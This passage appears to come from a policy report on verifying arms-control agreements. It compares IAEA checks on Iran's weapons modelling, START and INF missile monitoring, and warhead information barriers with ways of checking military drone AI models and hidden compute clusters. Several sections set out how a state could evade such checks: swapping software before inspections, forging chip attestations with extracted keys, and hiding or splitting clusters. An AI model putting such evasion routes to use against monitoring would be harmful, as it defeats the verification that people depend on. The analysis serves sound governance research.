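The ban is clearer than a promise to keep a model "narrow", but it still depends on what a program is simulating. Armed forces also model shock waves to design conventional explosives, and may use much the same program. But an input that describes a hollow sphere of uranium surrounded by explosives has few innocent explanations. An inspector could therefore often recognise a violation from the input files, but not from the program alone.

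### How the IAEA found earlier modelling

In December 2015, five months after the deal, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes the evidence for this conclusion.

Most of the evidence came from other governments. By November 2011 they had given the IAEA information about Iranian studies of component arrangements that would make sense only in an implosion bomb. The IAEA judged its information on Iran's suspected weapons work credible overall, because it came from many independent sources that agreed on the technical details, the people involved and the dates. Governments later supplied more information that fitted the earlier reports, including a description of a 2009 project to determine equations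 of state, which relate a material's pressure, density and temperature.

The IAEA also read scientific papers that Iranians had published openly, and asked Iran about them in October 2014. Iran said that the papers on neutron calculations came from the work of one researcher, whose doctoral thesis it showed to the IAEA in April 2015. When the IAEA compared the published papers with the secret studies that governments had described, it found matching passages and similarities in some dimensions and other values.

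These matches make it more likely that the secret studies were genuine, but they do not prove it, because a forger could have copied text and numbers from the published papers. The IAEA therefore also needed the agreement among its other sources.

Iran denied ever modelling a nuclear explosive device. It said that its modelling of high explosives was for conventional weapons, and refused to discuss that work because of its military importance. The IAEA accepted that some of the modelling could have had a conventional use, and described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* argues that such modelling is necessary for a weapon but not sufficient to design one, and that newspapers were wrong to say that Iran was actively designing a bomb until 2009.

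The IAEA did not report examining any of the computers involved. A finished calculation leaves no physical evidence comparable to the satellite images and samples the IAEA had from Parchin, a military site where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber. The images showed a large cylinder there in the summer of 2000. Although Iran had demolished nearby buildings and scraped the ground since 2012, the IAEA obtained samples in September 2015. These did not support Iran's claim that the main building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

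The finding came at least six years after the modelling ended. It helped establish what Iran already knew when the deal began, but it would not have met Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

### The 2017 dispute

Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in August 2017 that the IAEA was not properly checking Iran's compliance with Section T. The IAEA had not mentioned the section in its quarterly reports until June 2017, when it wrote in one sentence that verification "continues". They wanted Iran to declare all the relevant activities and equipment, and the IAEA to inspect them routinely, as it inspected the enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors could then visit without first accusing Iran of anything.

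On 26 September the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that "our tools are limited". He explained that Iran had promised elsewhere in the deal to make declarations, accept safeguards or grant access, but had made no such promise in Section T. Russia held that the IAEA had no authority over the section because the text did not mention the agency. Western governments and the IAEA disagreed, according to Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). The American ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley, replied that the deal would mean nothing unless the parties shared an understanding of its terms, in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017).

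The deal's supporters thought the IAEA already had the rights it needed. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) pointed out that the Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments under the deal. The agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of its work on Section T under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could use Section Q, which let it demand access to any site where it suspected a breach. If Iran refused, the other parties could eventually restore sanctions.

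Blanc also doubted that the extra tools would help, because Iran's declaration would almost certainly be incomplete and misleading, and intelligence was a better guide. The IAEA had also asked the parties to agree on detailed specifications for suspicious equipment, but Blanc warned that Iran might then feel free to use anything just below the limits. The American experience with supercomputers gives that warning some support, since exporters sometimes replaced them with slower models that needed no licence.

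Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* adds that an outright ban makes an accusation easier to prove, because nobody has to show how Iran intended to use the results. It concedes that a declaration and regular inspections would be reassuring.

The supporters were right about the IAEA's legal authority, but inspectors can make little use of a right of access if they do not know where to go. The estimate of 90 to 95 per cent was for all of Section T, much of which concerns cameras and other equipment that inspectors can see. Albright and Heinonen's comparison with Natanz also fits the equipment better than the modelling. Natanz is a large plant in a known place, with uranium that inspectors can measure, whereas a scientist can run a simple bomb model on a personal computer in any office.

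A declaration might still have helped. Iran could have listed its supercomputers, the main programs it used to model explosions and the institutes that ran them. Inspectors could not have confirmed that the list was complete, but if a government later discovered an unlisted program, Iran would have had to explain both the program and its omission.

### Allegations based on published papers

In September 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security, the American research group that Albright founded, alleged that Iran was probably violating the modelling ban. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific papers and closely examined 157, including simulations of materials and reactions that could be relevant to nuclear weapons. They argue that Iran has spread the work across universities and describes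 it as civilian or conventional military research. They also quote an Iranian defence ministry spokesman, who said that SPND, the military research organisation they consider central to any weapons effort, had contracts with 100 universities.

The survey is good evidence that Iran has many scientists with relevant skills, but much weaker evidence of a violation. Gorwitz and colleagues chose the 157 papers for dealing with technology relevant to weapons, so the number does not show that Iran publishes an unusual amount of such work. A comparison with papers from a country that has reactors and a modern army but no suspected bomb programme would have been more informative.

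To see how much the papers could change a reader's mind, suppose that Iran would publish papers like these with a probability of 95 per cent if it were violating the ban, and 80 per cent if it were not. Someone who thought a violation as likely as not beforehand should then raise the probability only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent.

These figures are only illustrative. Gorwitz and colleagues would presumably put the second much lower, but they say that such modelling is easy to disguise and that the cover stories are often hard to assess.

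The IAEA's 2015 finding had a firmer basis than the 2024 allegation, which relies mainly on published papers. For the earlier finding, the agency could compare such papers with separate information from governments. A government with secret information might be able to confirm the 2024 allegation, but inspectors now have almost no access in Iran and cannot follow it up.

### Access to the computer, or a clear rule

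The supercomputer safeguards gave American officials access to computers and, in New Delhi, the power to control who used one. The safeguards failed mainly because powerful computers multiplied faster than anyone could supervise them, and partly because even an expert could not always tell a permitted calculation from a forbidden one. Section T's rule was clearer and did not become outdated as computers improved. But it gave the IAEA no list of computers, no routine visits and no records to audit, so the agency depended on other governments' intelligence and on what Iranian scientists chose to publish.

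Adding 1991-style safeguards to Section T would have been difficult. Iran would have had to accept foreign auditors at its universities and military laboratories, and a bomb designer could still have used an unsupervised personal computer. The United States could impose guards on India's Cray because India could not yet build its own supercomputer.

The two states in the running case could try such safeguards at the data centres where they train models for their drones. An auditor there would have one advantage over the experts who worried about Israel's aircraft calculations. The auditor could often tell whether a program was training a general model, because learning from a million photographs of tanks looks quite different from learning from a large part of the internet's text. But a rival who saw the photographs would also learn what the target recogniser had been trained to look for.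 And a state that wanted a general model could download one instead of training it at the supervised data centre.

Under a ban like Section T, the two states would not have to argue about intentions, because any general model in a drone would be a violation. But their evidence would probably consist of intelligence reports, published papers and similarities between documents, as the IAEA's did in 2015. They would also have no body like the IAEA to judge it, and each state would have to accuse the other using secrets it might not want to reveal.

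The history of the thresholds is most relevant to the proposal to cap each drone's memory. American officials had to keep raising their limits as ordinary computers became faster, whereas the two states would have to keep lowering their cap as developers fitted more ability into smaller models. Raising the export limits pleased computer companies and required nobody to give anything up, but lowering the memory cap would make some drones already in service illegal unless their owners modified or scrapped them. The two states would therefore be wise to agree at the start how often to review the cap and how long each side would have to comply.

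## Copies and updates: knowing that the inspected software is the software in use

A memory cap limits how large a model a drone can carry, but inspectors would still have to find out which model that is. Suppose they examine a drone in May and find a harmless target recogniser. To conclude that the other state is keeping its promise in June, they need evidence for three separate claims:

- identity: the item they examined is the one its owner declared;
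- continuity: nobody has changed or swapped it since;
- completeness: the owner has no others.

Inspectors often combine these claims, but evidence for one can fail to support another. An unbroken seal on a box supports continuity, meaning that the contents have not changed since inspectors sealed it, but the box may have held a dummy from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also divides verification into separate claims that together establish compliance.

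### Serial numbers, seals and a factory gate

Under START, American monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory in Russia recorded the unique number of every SS-25 and SS-27 missile that left. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that supplied the monitors, describes their work. If an inspector later saw a missile at a base, its number was evidence that it was the same one that had left the factory. The records also helped a little in checking for undeclared missiles, because a missile with an unrecorded number would have pointed to a secret stock.

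A missile's serial number does not show whether anyone has opened the missile. Inspectors use seals, tags and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has changed or swapped an item. In September 2026 the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, as it had of Iran's centrifuges, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). Measuring the uranium again would not show where it had been in the meantime.

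Completeness is the hardest claim to support because inspectors have to show that something does not exist. The INF Treaty partly addressed this by letting inspectors watch a factory gate. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and went on assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage and canister. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors there day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

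The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, but the canister hid the difference. The American inspectors could look inside an opened canister eight times a year. They also brought an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to measure the missile through the canister. FAS recounts that Soviet officials first had to approve CargoScan's technical documents and operating procedures. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Soviet officials were concerned about its operating parameters and its powerful X-rays.

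CargoScan was worth the dispute over it. If 80 canisters had left the plant in a year and four had held SS-20s, opening eight at random would have had only a 35 per cent chance of exposing at least one missile, whereas X-raying every canister with CargoScan could have exposed all four.

Watching a factory's gate helps inspectors account only for the missiles that leave through it. The inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen a missile that left another plant or was already in a depot. The method also relies on missiles being large. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors could ignore most cargo less than 3.68 metres long, but someone can carry a model out of a building on a pocket-sized drive.

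### A green light for a secret object

Warheads present a further difficulty because inspectors are not allowed to examine them closely. An information barrier is an instrument that measures a secret object, compares the result with an agreed standard and reports only whether they match.

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier in 2007 and tested it in June 2009 in a mock weapons plant in Norway. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes the exercise. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons, which Torland had invited to watch the dismantling of one bomb. The two countries swapped their real roles to reduce the risk of revealing weapon secrets. The exercise used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

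The barrier was a radiation detector and a box of electronics. The detector recorded the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container, and software checked whether they matched the declared material. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The box then deleted the measurements. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb moved through the plant and got a green light each time.

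Between measurements, the inspectors had to make sure that nobody swapped the container. They swept rooms for hidden radioactive material and sealed them from the inside. Each seal contained glitter scattered in glue, which formed a pattern that would be very hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the seals and later flicked between old and new photographs to spot differences. Cameras covered ceilings and unused doors.

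These precautions had flaws. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and the covers over secret tools could have hidden a shielded container. The inspectors still reported high confidence that they had kept track of the declared object throughout.

The inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin. A green light showed only that the container held the right radioactive material, and Torland could have put the same material in a dummy bomb. The UK-Norway Initiative calls this the "initialisation problem". The exercise therefore gave good evidence that the object was the same one throughout, but weak evidence that it was an Odin. It also did not test whether Torland had only ten bombs.

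A later version of the barrier checked whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above a threshold, which made a dummy harder to build. The British and Norwegian team tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), but described it as a research tool that was not ready for inspections.

### Why both sides must trust the instrument

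A barrier that shows only a coloured light gives the inspector no data to check. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), the host worries that the instrument will leak secret measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has hidden a switch in it that turns the light green whatever is in the container. The inspector could look for such a switch by taking the instrument home and examining it, but the host may not allow that once the instrument has measured a real warhead. Kütt and Glaser found that nearly 30 years of research had not produced a barrier that both sides would accept.

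One remedy is to design the instrument jointly. The British and Norwegian team wrote its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in low-level code closer to what the processor runs, to find out which was easier to check. Kütt and Glaser instead based their information barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, which leaves little room to hide anything. The processor's designers in the 1970s also had no reason to plan a back door for warhead inspections. The system detected subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

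Kütt and Glaser's barrier compares each object with a recording made from a trusted example. Inspectors could obtain this example by choosing a warhead at random from a missile in service. That would ease the initialisation problem, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. But the recording contains secret information, so the two sides have to store it where neither can read or alter it.

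### What a hash can support

A hash is a much better reference than the recording of a warhead, because nobody can work out a file from its hash. In CSET's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. A small change to the text would produce a completely different string, and finding a second text with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computing.

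An inspector who matches a drone's file to the declared hash in May and again in June knows that it was the declared file both times. The file needs no physical tag, such as glitter set in glue. Hashing it again can confirm that it is the declared file even after a long gap in inspections, but cannot show what the drone ran during the gap.

The hash does not solve the initialisation problem, which here means establishing that the model in the declared file is narrow. It also does not show that the declaration is complete, since the owner may have other models elsewhere.

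The hash of a stored file also does not prove that the drone is running it. If the inspector asks the drone's own software for the hash, altered software can return the expected answer from memory. The inspector can prevent this by choosing a random number and asking for the hash of that number and the file together. But the drone could store the approved file only to compute these hashes and fly with another. To leave no room for a second file, the inspector could fill all the spare storage with random data and then hash everything. That works only if the inspector knows how much storage the drone has.

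### CSET's proposals for inspecting part of a drone

To reduce how much of a weapon's software a rival has to see, CSET's 2021 paper proposes dividing the weapon into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume may contain AI, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. If an agreement forbids AI from firing the weapon, the firing system becomes a verification zone, but the fuel system can stay secret. The firing system fails the inspection if it takes instructions from a quarantine zone, because an AI might have sent them.

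CSET would put a checkpoint between the zones, a short program that passes only certain instructions. The checkpoint could let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but block it from sending the command to fire. A program this short would be much easier for an inspector to understand than a model.

The two states in the running case could build a checkpoint that passes only the positions of tanks in a camera image. A general model behind it could not plan a route or fire, but it could still select the target by reporting only one of the tanks. CSET also concedes that the parts of existing systems may be too interconnected to separate, so the states might have to redesign many of their drones.

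CSET also suggests looking for AI chips in the parts of a weapon that should have no AI. This is less intrusive than reading software, but it is of little use here because even the permitted recogniser may run on an AI chip. CSET adds that a small drone may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor.

To detect changes made after an inspection, CSET proposes two devices, both still theoretical. One would periodically hash the drone's software and broadcast the result. The other would learn the pattern of electromagnetic radiation that the drone's electronics give off while running approved software, and report any unfamiliar pattern. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, detected malicious software with a similar method more than 99 per cent of the time. But power lines, radar jamming and ageing chips also change the pattern, as would every legitimate update.

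### What attestation adds

Attestation could do the work of CSET's hashing device inside the drone's own chip, with these steps:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in a protected part of the chip.
2. When the drone starts, the protected part hashes the software as it loads.
3. The rival sends a random number, as in the proposed location checks for exported chips.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hash.
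5. The rival checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash is on the approved list.

The inspector no longer has to trust the drone's ordinary software to report on itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a model's weights once at startup and ties every later output to that hash.

However, a hash taken at startup may be out of date a minute later. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns that an attacker may replace the weights after the chip has measured them. Recent research therefore aims for "proof of execution", in which the chip signs a statement that a particular program ran to the end and produced a particular result.

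*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) achieved this on a small, cheap chip of the kind found in sensors. The protected part of such a chip has only tens of kilobytes of memory, too little for a model, so the model ran in ordinary memory while a small protected program guarded it. The proof shows that the input came from the device's own camera and that the intended model produced the result. The checker does not need to see the picture, which would suit an army that wants to keep its drones' images from a rival. The proof added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to the running time. This implies that a single run took more than a second, so a drone following a moving vehicle would need a faster chip.

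The method also assumes an honest model provider. Kiri and colleagues reason that the provider gains nothing from cheating, because it already chooses the model. But in the running case, the provider is the drone's owner, the party under suspicion. A proof also covers only the results that the owner submits. The owner could prove that the approved recogniser found one tank and use a general model for everything else.

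Zero-knowledge proofs could prove mathematically what a computer did, without a trusted chip. But *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the normal training time even for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

### Whom the two states would have to trust

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the protected mode of AMD's server processors, lists the manufacturer, its built-in software and the cryptography as things a user has to trust. It says the guarantee does not cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

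That exclusion is serious because a drone's owner always has physical access to it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) reports that attackers can extract the signing keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and then forge attestations. It recommends that a neutral third party run the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation does not show who physically controls the computer. These attacks were on servers, and a drone's chip might require different ones, but Kiri and colleagues' guarantee also excludes physical attacks.

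A neutral host could not keep a thousand military drones, but it could help with the initialisation problem. *Attestable Audit* proposes running an auditing program in a protected computer to check a property of secret software and certify the result without disclosing the software, as an information barrier for files. The two states could have a model tested this way before adding its hash to the approved list, but they would still have to agree on a test for narrowness. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), anyone who checks such a certificate needs reference values from a trusted authority, so the two states would also need someone they both trust to set those values.

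*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that knowing which software a chip has loaded does not show that the software is harmless. For ordinary programs, it recommends that auditors read the source code and that anyone be able to build an identical program from it. Auditors could do this for a drone's checkpoint, but a model's weights have no readable source.

The choice of chip maker would also be contentious, because if the maker is based in one of the two states, the other will suspect it of keeping spare keys or leaving a back door. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each side supply its own security processor, and that the device lock itself if the two processors give different answers. Neither side would have to trust the other's chip, but both would have to trust the case around the chips and the part that compares their answers.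 The paper also recommends testing a random sample of finished devices. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors who tested one device in 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them.

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that proving that a deployed model is the same as the tested one would be feasible in one to four years, but left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. For drones, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) adds that managing cryptographic keys across large fleets may be difficult. Some schemes instead check a whole swarm at once, including SEDA, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes.

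### Fifty-eight checks

Until the two states trust attestation, they could send inspectors to hash the files themselves. Suppose one state declares 1,000 drones and has put altered software on 50 of them, or 5 per cent. If inspectors choose 58 drones at random, they find at least one altered drone with a probability of about

1 − 0.95^58 ≈ 95 per cent.

This is a small burden for a high chance of detection, but detection depends on the altered software still being there when inspectors arrive. With notice of the visit, one technician could restore all 50 drones in just over four hours, working at five minutes a drone as in the challenge at the drone base.

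The 58 checks also cannot detect undeclared copies. The owner might have another 200 drones in a warehouse, or keep a general model on a server ready for use. Even checking all 1,000 declared drones would not reveal either. Numbering the drones would help a little, as it did with missiles, because a crashed or captured drone with an unlisted number would be evidence of a secret stock. But numbering would not expose an undeclared model file, which can be kept off the drones until someone loads it.

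### When the software changes every month

The example so far assumes that the approved file stays the same, but an army has good reasons to change it. Enemies repaint their tanks and build decoys, and engineers find faults. If the owner wanted a new version every month, inspectors would have to make 58 checks a month, or 696 a year, to keep the same 95 per cent chance for each version. Each version would also need its own test, since under a type rule one forbidden version would count against every drone that carried it.

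The two states could require approval before each update. The owner would submit the new file to the neutral host, which would test it and add its hash to the list. The drones could enforce the rule through secure boot, in which a chip starts only software with a valid signature. If every file needed signatures from both states, an unapproved version could run only if someone bypassed the chip's check.

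The military drawback is delay. Suppose approval takes 30 days, and a third country's new camouflage cuts the share of tanks that the recogniser finds from 90 to 60 per cent. If the drones meet 20 tanks a day, they would miss 180 more during the wait than with an immediate update. A rival that sympathised with the third country might deliberately delay its approval. Few governments would let a rival delay fixes to their weapons during a war.

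Alternatively, the two states could limit updates to two a year, each approved in advance. Inspectors would need only two tests and 116 checks a year. But a rival who found a way to fool the recogniser just after the January update could keep using that method until July. The states could allow a few emergency updates, though a state that wanted to cheat would probably save its forbidden version for one of these.

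Inspection after the fact is the least burdensome rule for the owner, but it gives the rival the least protection. The owner could install any update at once, but would have to send the update's hash to the rival the same day. Later, inspectors would pick some of the year's hashes and ask for the matching files to test. The owner could not substitute a less capable version, because its hash would be different. If the owner claimed to have lost a file, the states could count that version as general. But if one of the year's 12 versions was forbidden and inspectors tested three, they would have only a 25 per cent chance of picking it.

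The table assumes that approval takes 30 days and that the owner installs only files it has submitted or reported.

| Rule | Versions a year | Longest wait for a needed update | Longest use of a forbidden version before a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every version | 12 | 30 days | None |
| Two approved updates | 2 | About six months | None |
| Yearly inspection after the fact | 12 | None | About a year |

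Two rivals would probably do best to allow two approved updates a year, plus a few emergency updates that the owner reports by hash and submits for testing within weeks. An army could then repair a serious fault at once, and a forbidden version could not stay in service for long without a test.

None of these rules would restrain a state that had decided to abandon the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a state can stop reporting at any moment, and asks how to keep it from replacing restricted chips with unrestricted ones during a war. The paper suggests that verification could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. The other side would have little time to respond, because ten technicians could load a general model onto all 1,000 drones in a little over eight hours.

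## Hidden models and visible hardware: proposals for inspecting AI and their critics

Technicians can load a trained general model onto 1,000 drones in a day, but training the most capable models takes buildings full of AI chips. Many proposals for AI inspection would therefore have inspectors check the chips instead of the models. These checks would be less effective against a cheating state that gets a model without training it, because storing or running a model takes far less equipment than training one.

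### What it takes to store, run or train a model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is a general-purpose model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the cloud computing company Spheron. A state could store it on one portable drive in a desk.

A small general model can run on one good computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

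Running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a server. The cloud company Spheron used one with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and DigitalOcean, another cloud company, reports that the previous version needs at least the same hardware. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Training is on another scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in northern China with the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, as in the earlier example of chip accounts, the site could finish a training run of 10^26 calculations in

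10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days.

| Task | Equipment | Power | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store Kimi K3.1 Pro | One portable drive | None in a drawer | Hundreds of dollars |
| Run a small general model | One gaming chip | Under 1 kW | Under $2,500 for the chip |
| Run Kimi K3.1 Pro | Eight B300 chips | Under 20 kW | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Train with 10^25 calculations in a month | 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | $800 million |
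| Train with 10^26 calculations in five weeks | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 170 MW | $6.4 billion |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the power figure for 10,000 H100s, and the cost is based on Horinger's price per unit of computing. Horinger uses about twice as much power per unit, so a state limited to Chinese chips would have more power use to hide.

### The argument for inspecting hardware

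The argument has four premises:

1. A state needs a large cluster, meaning thousands of linked chips, to train a general model.
2. Other states can see large clusters.
3. Inspectors can count chips.
4. Inspectors can check what a cluster is computing without learning its owner's secrets.

If all four are true, a state that trains a general model has to do so under inspection or run a high risk of getting caught. A state could still have a general model that it obtained without training it.

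### Do general models need large clusters?

The leading AI developers use large numbers of chips. The computing used to train the top language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to that of 1.5 million H100 chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

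But any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

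These are the costs of running models, not of training them. They matter for concealment because a cheaper model often needs fewer chips. If the whole fall in cost came from needing fewer chips, a task that takes eight chips today would take one after about 10 months at the 13-fold rate, or just over 15 months at a fivefold rate. The number of chips needed is probably falling more slowly, because some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and perhaps from thinner profit margins.

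Small models can also gain ability from large ones through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's answers. This takes far less computing than training the large model did. A state could train a large model openly for civilian use and then distil a drone model from it somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for preventing this, including a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 calculations. But 100 H100s could perform that many calculations in 29 days and would fit in a 12-metre container.

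A state can also download a model instead of training one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An agreement could forbid developers to publish more weights, but it could not recall copies people already have.

Defenders of hardware inspection can rightly reply that somebody still has to train the large model before anyone can distil or download it. Inspection could therefore delay the spread of each new ability. Lamberth and Scharre consider training the best stage for controlling access through computing power, because a trained model spreads easily and takes much less computing to run. They report that open equivalents of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, appeared after 14 months. Epoch AI's four-month gap is a different measure, but the comparison suggests that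 the delay has shortened. The first premise therefore holds for the newest and most capable models, but not for general models as a whole.

### How small a cluster can satellites find?

Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can watch a large cluster. Epoch AI's analysts saw workers clearing the land in October 2023. They judged that the first building was operating by June 2025 because some of its cooling fans were blurred in an image. In March 2026 they saw what looked like water vapour above its cooling towers. They estimated the site's computing power from the cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available to Huawei.

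The 20 months between clearing the land and running the first building would give a rival time to respond, as Nitze's standard requires. Daley's complaint that inspectors may find a forbidden model too late to prevent its spread is weaker here, because the warning comes before training starts.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd beside a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 can use ordinary air-conditioning units.

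Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test of an image classifier that picks out data centres in satellite pictures. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit, and an inspector would need the local utility's help to get them. A 10 MW load that hardly changes between day and night would stand out from the loads of most commercial buildings. But aluminium smelters and paper mills also run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States.

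Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on how much training the agreement allows. For four of the eight proposals, the table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach the amount of training they ban, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

| Proposal | Calculations banned above | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
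| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal to enforce a limit of 10^27 calculations, but they could not enforce a limit of 10^24, because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could exceed that in a month.

All this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the chips. A determined state could put them inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or divide them among several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But the equipment for a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $8 billion at Horinger's prices, and the owner would also have to hide the building work, the power supply and the staff, any of whom might talk. Splitting the cluster slows training because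 chips at different sites take longer to exchange results, although developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that small secret data centres may escape monitoring. It argues that monitoring is still worthwhile, because a violator could not use forbidden methods in the largest data centres. That is a good argument if the danger lies in the very largest models, but it does not cover models for drones, which do not need data centres of that size.

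### Counting the world's AI chips

A state that cannot see every building could try to track AI chips instead, which is easier because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could in principle record every new AI chip, as American monitors recorded missiles leaving Votkinsk.

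They would have more trouble with the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also surveyed large data centres, but could match only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific buildings. It did not try to cover smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

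A million chips is a very high upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If all of them were H100s in one place, they could finish a run of 10^26 calculations in three days. Nobody thinks one owner has them all, but smugglers move chips in bulk. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth went to China through Malaysia.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that chip controls can work even if some chips evade them, because a violator has to gather a large number of chips in one place. Old stocks also matter less as the world's total grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a hidden stock of one million chips would fall from about 5 per cent of the total today to 0.8 per cent in two years.

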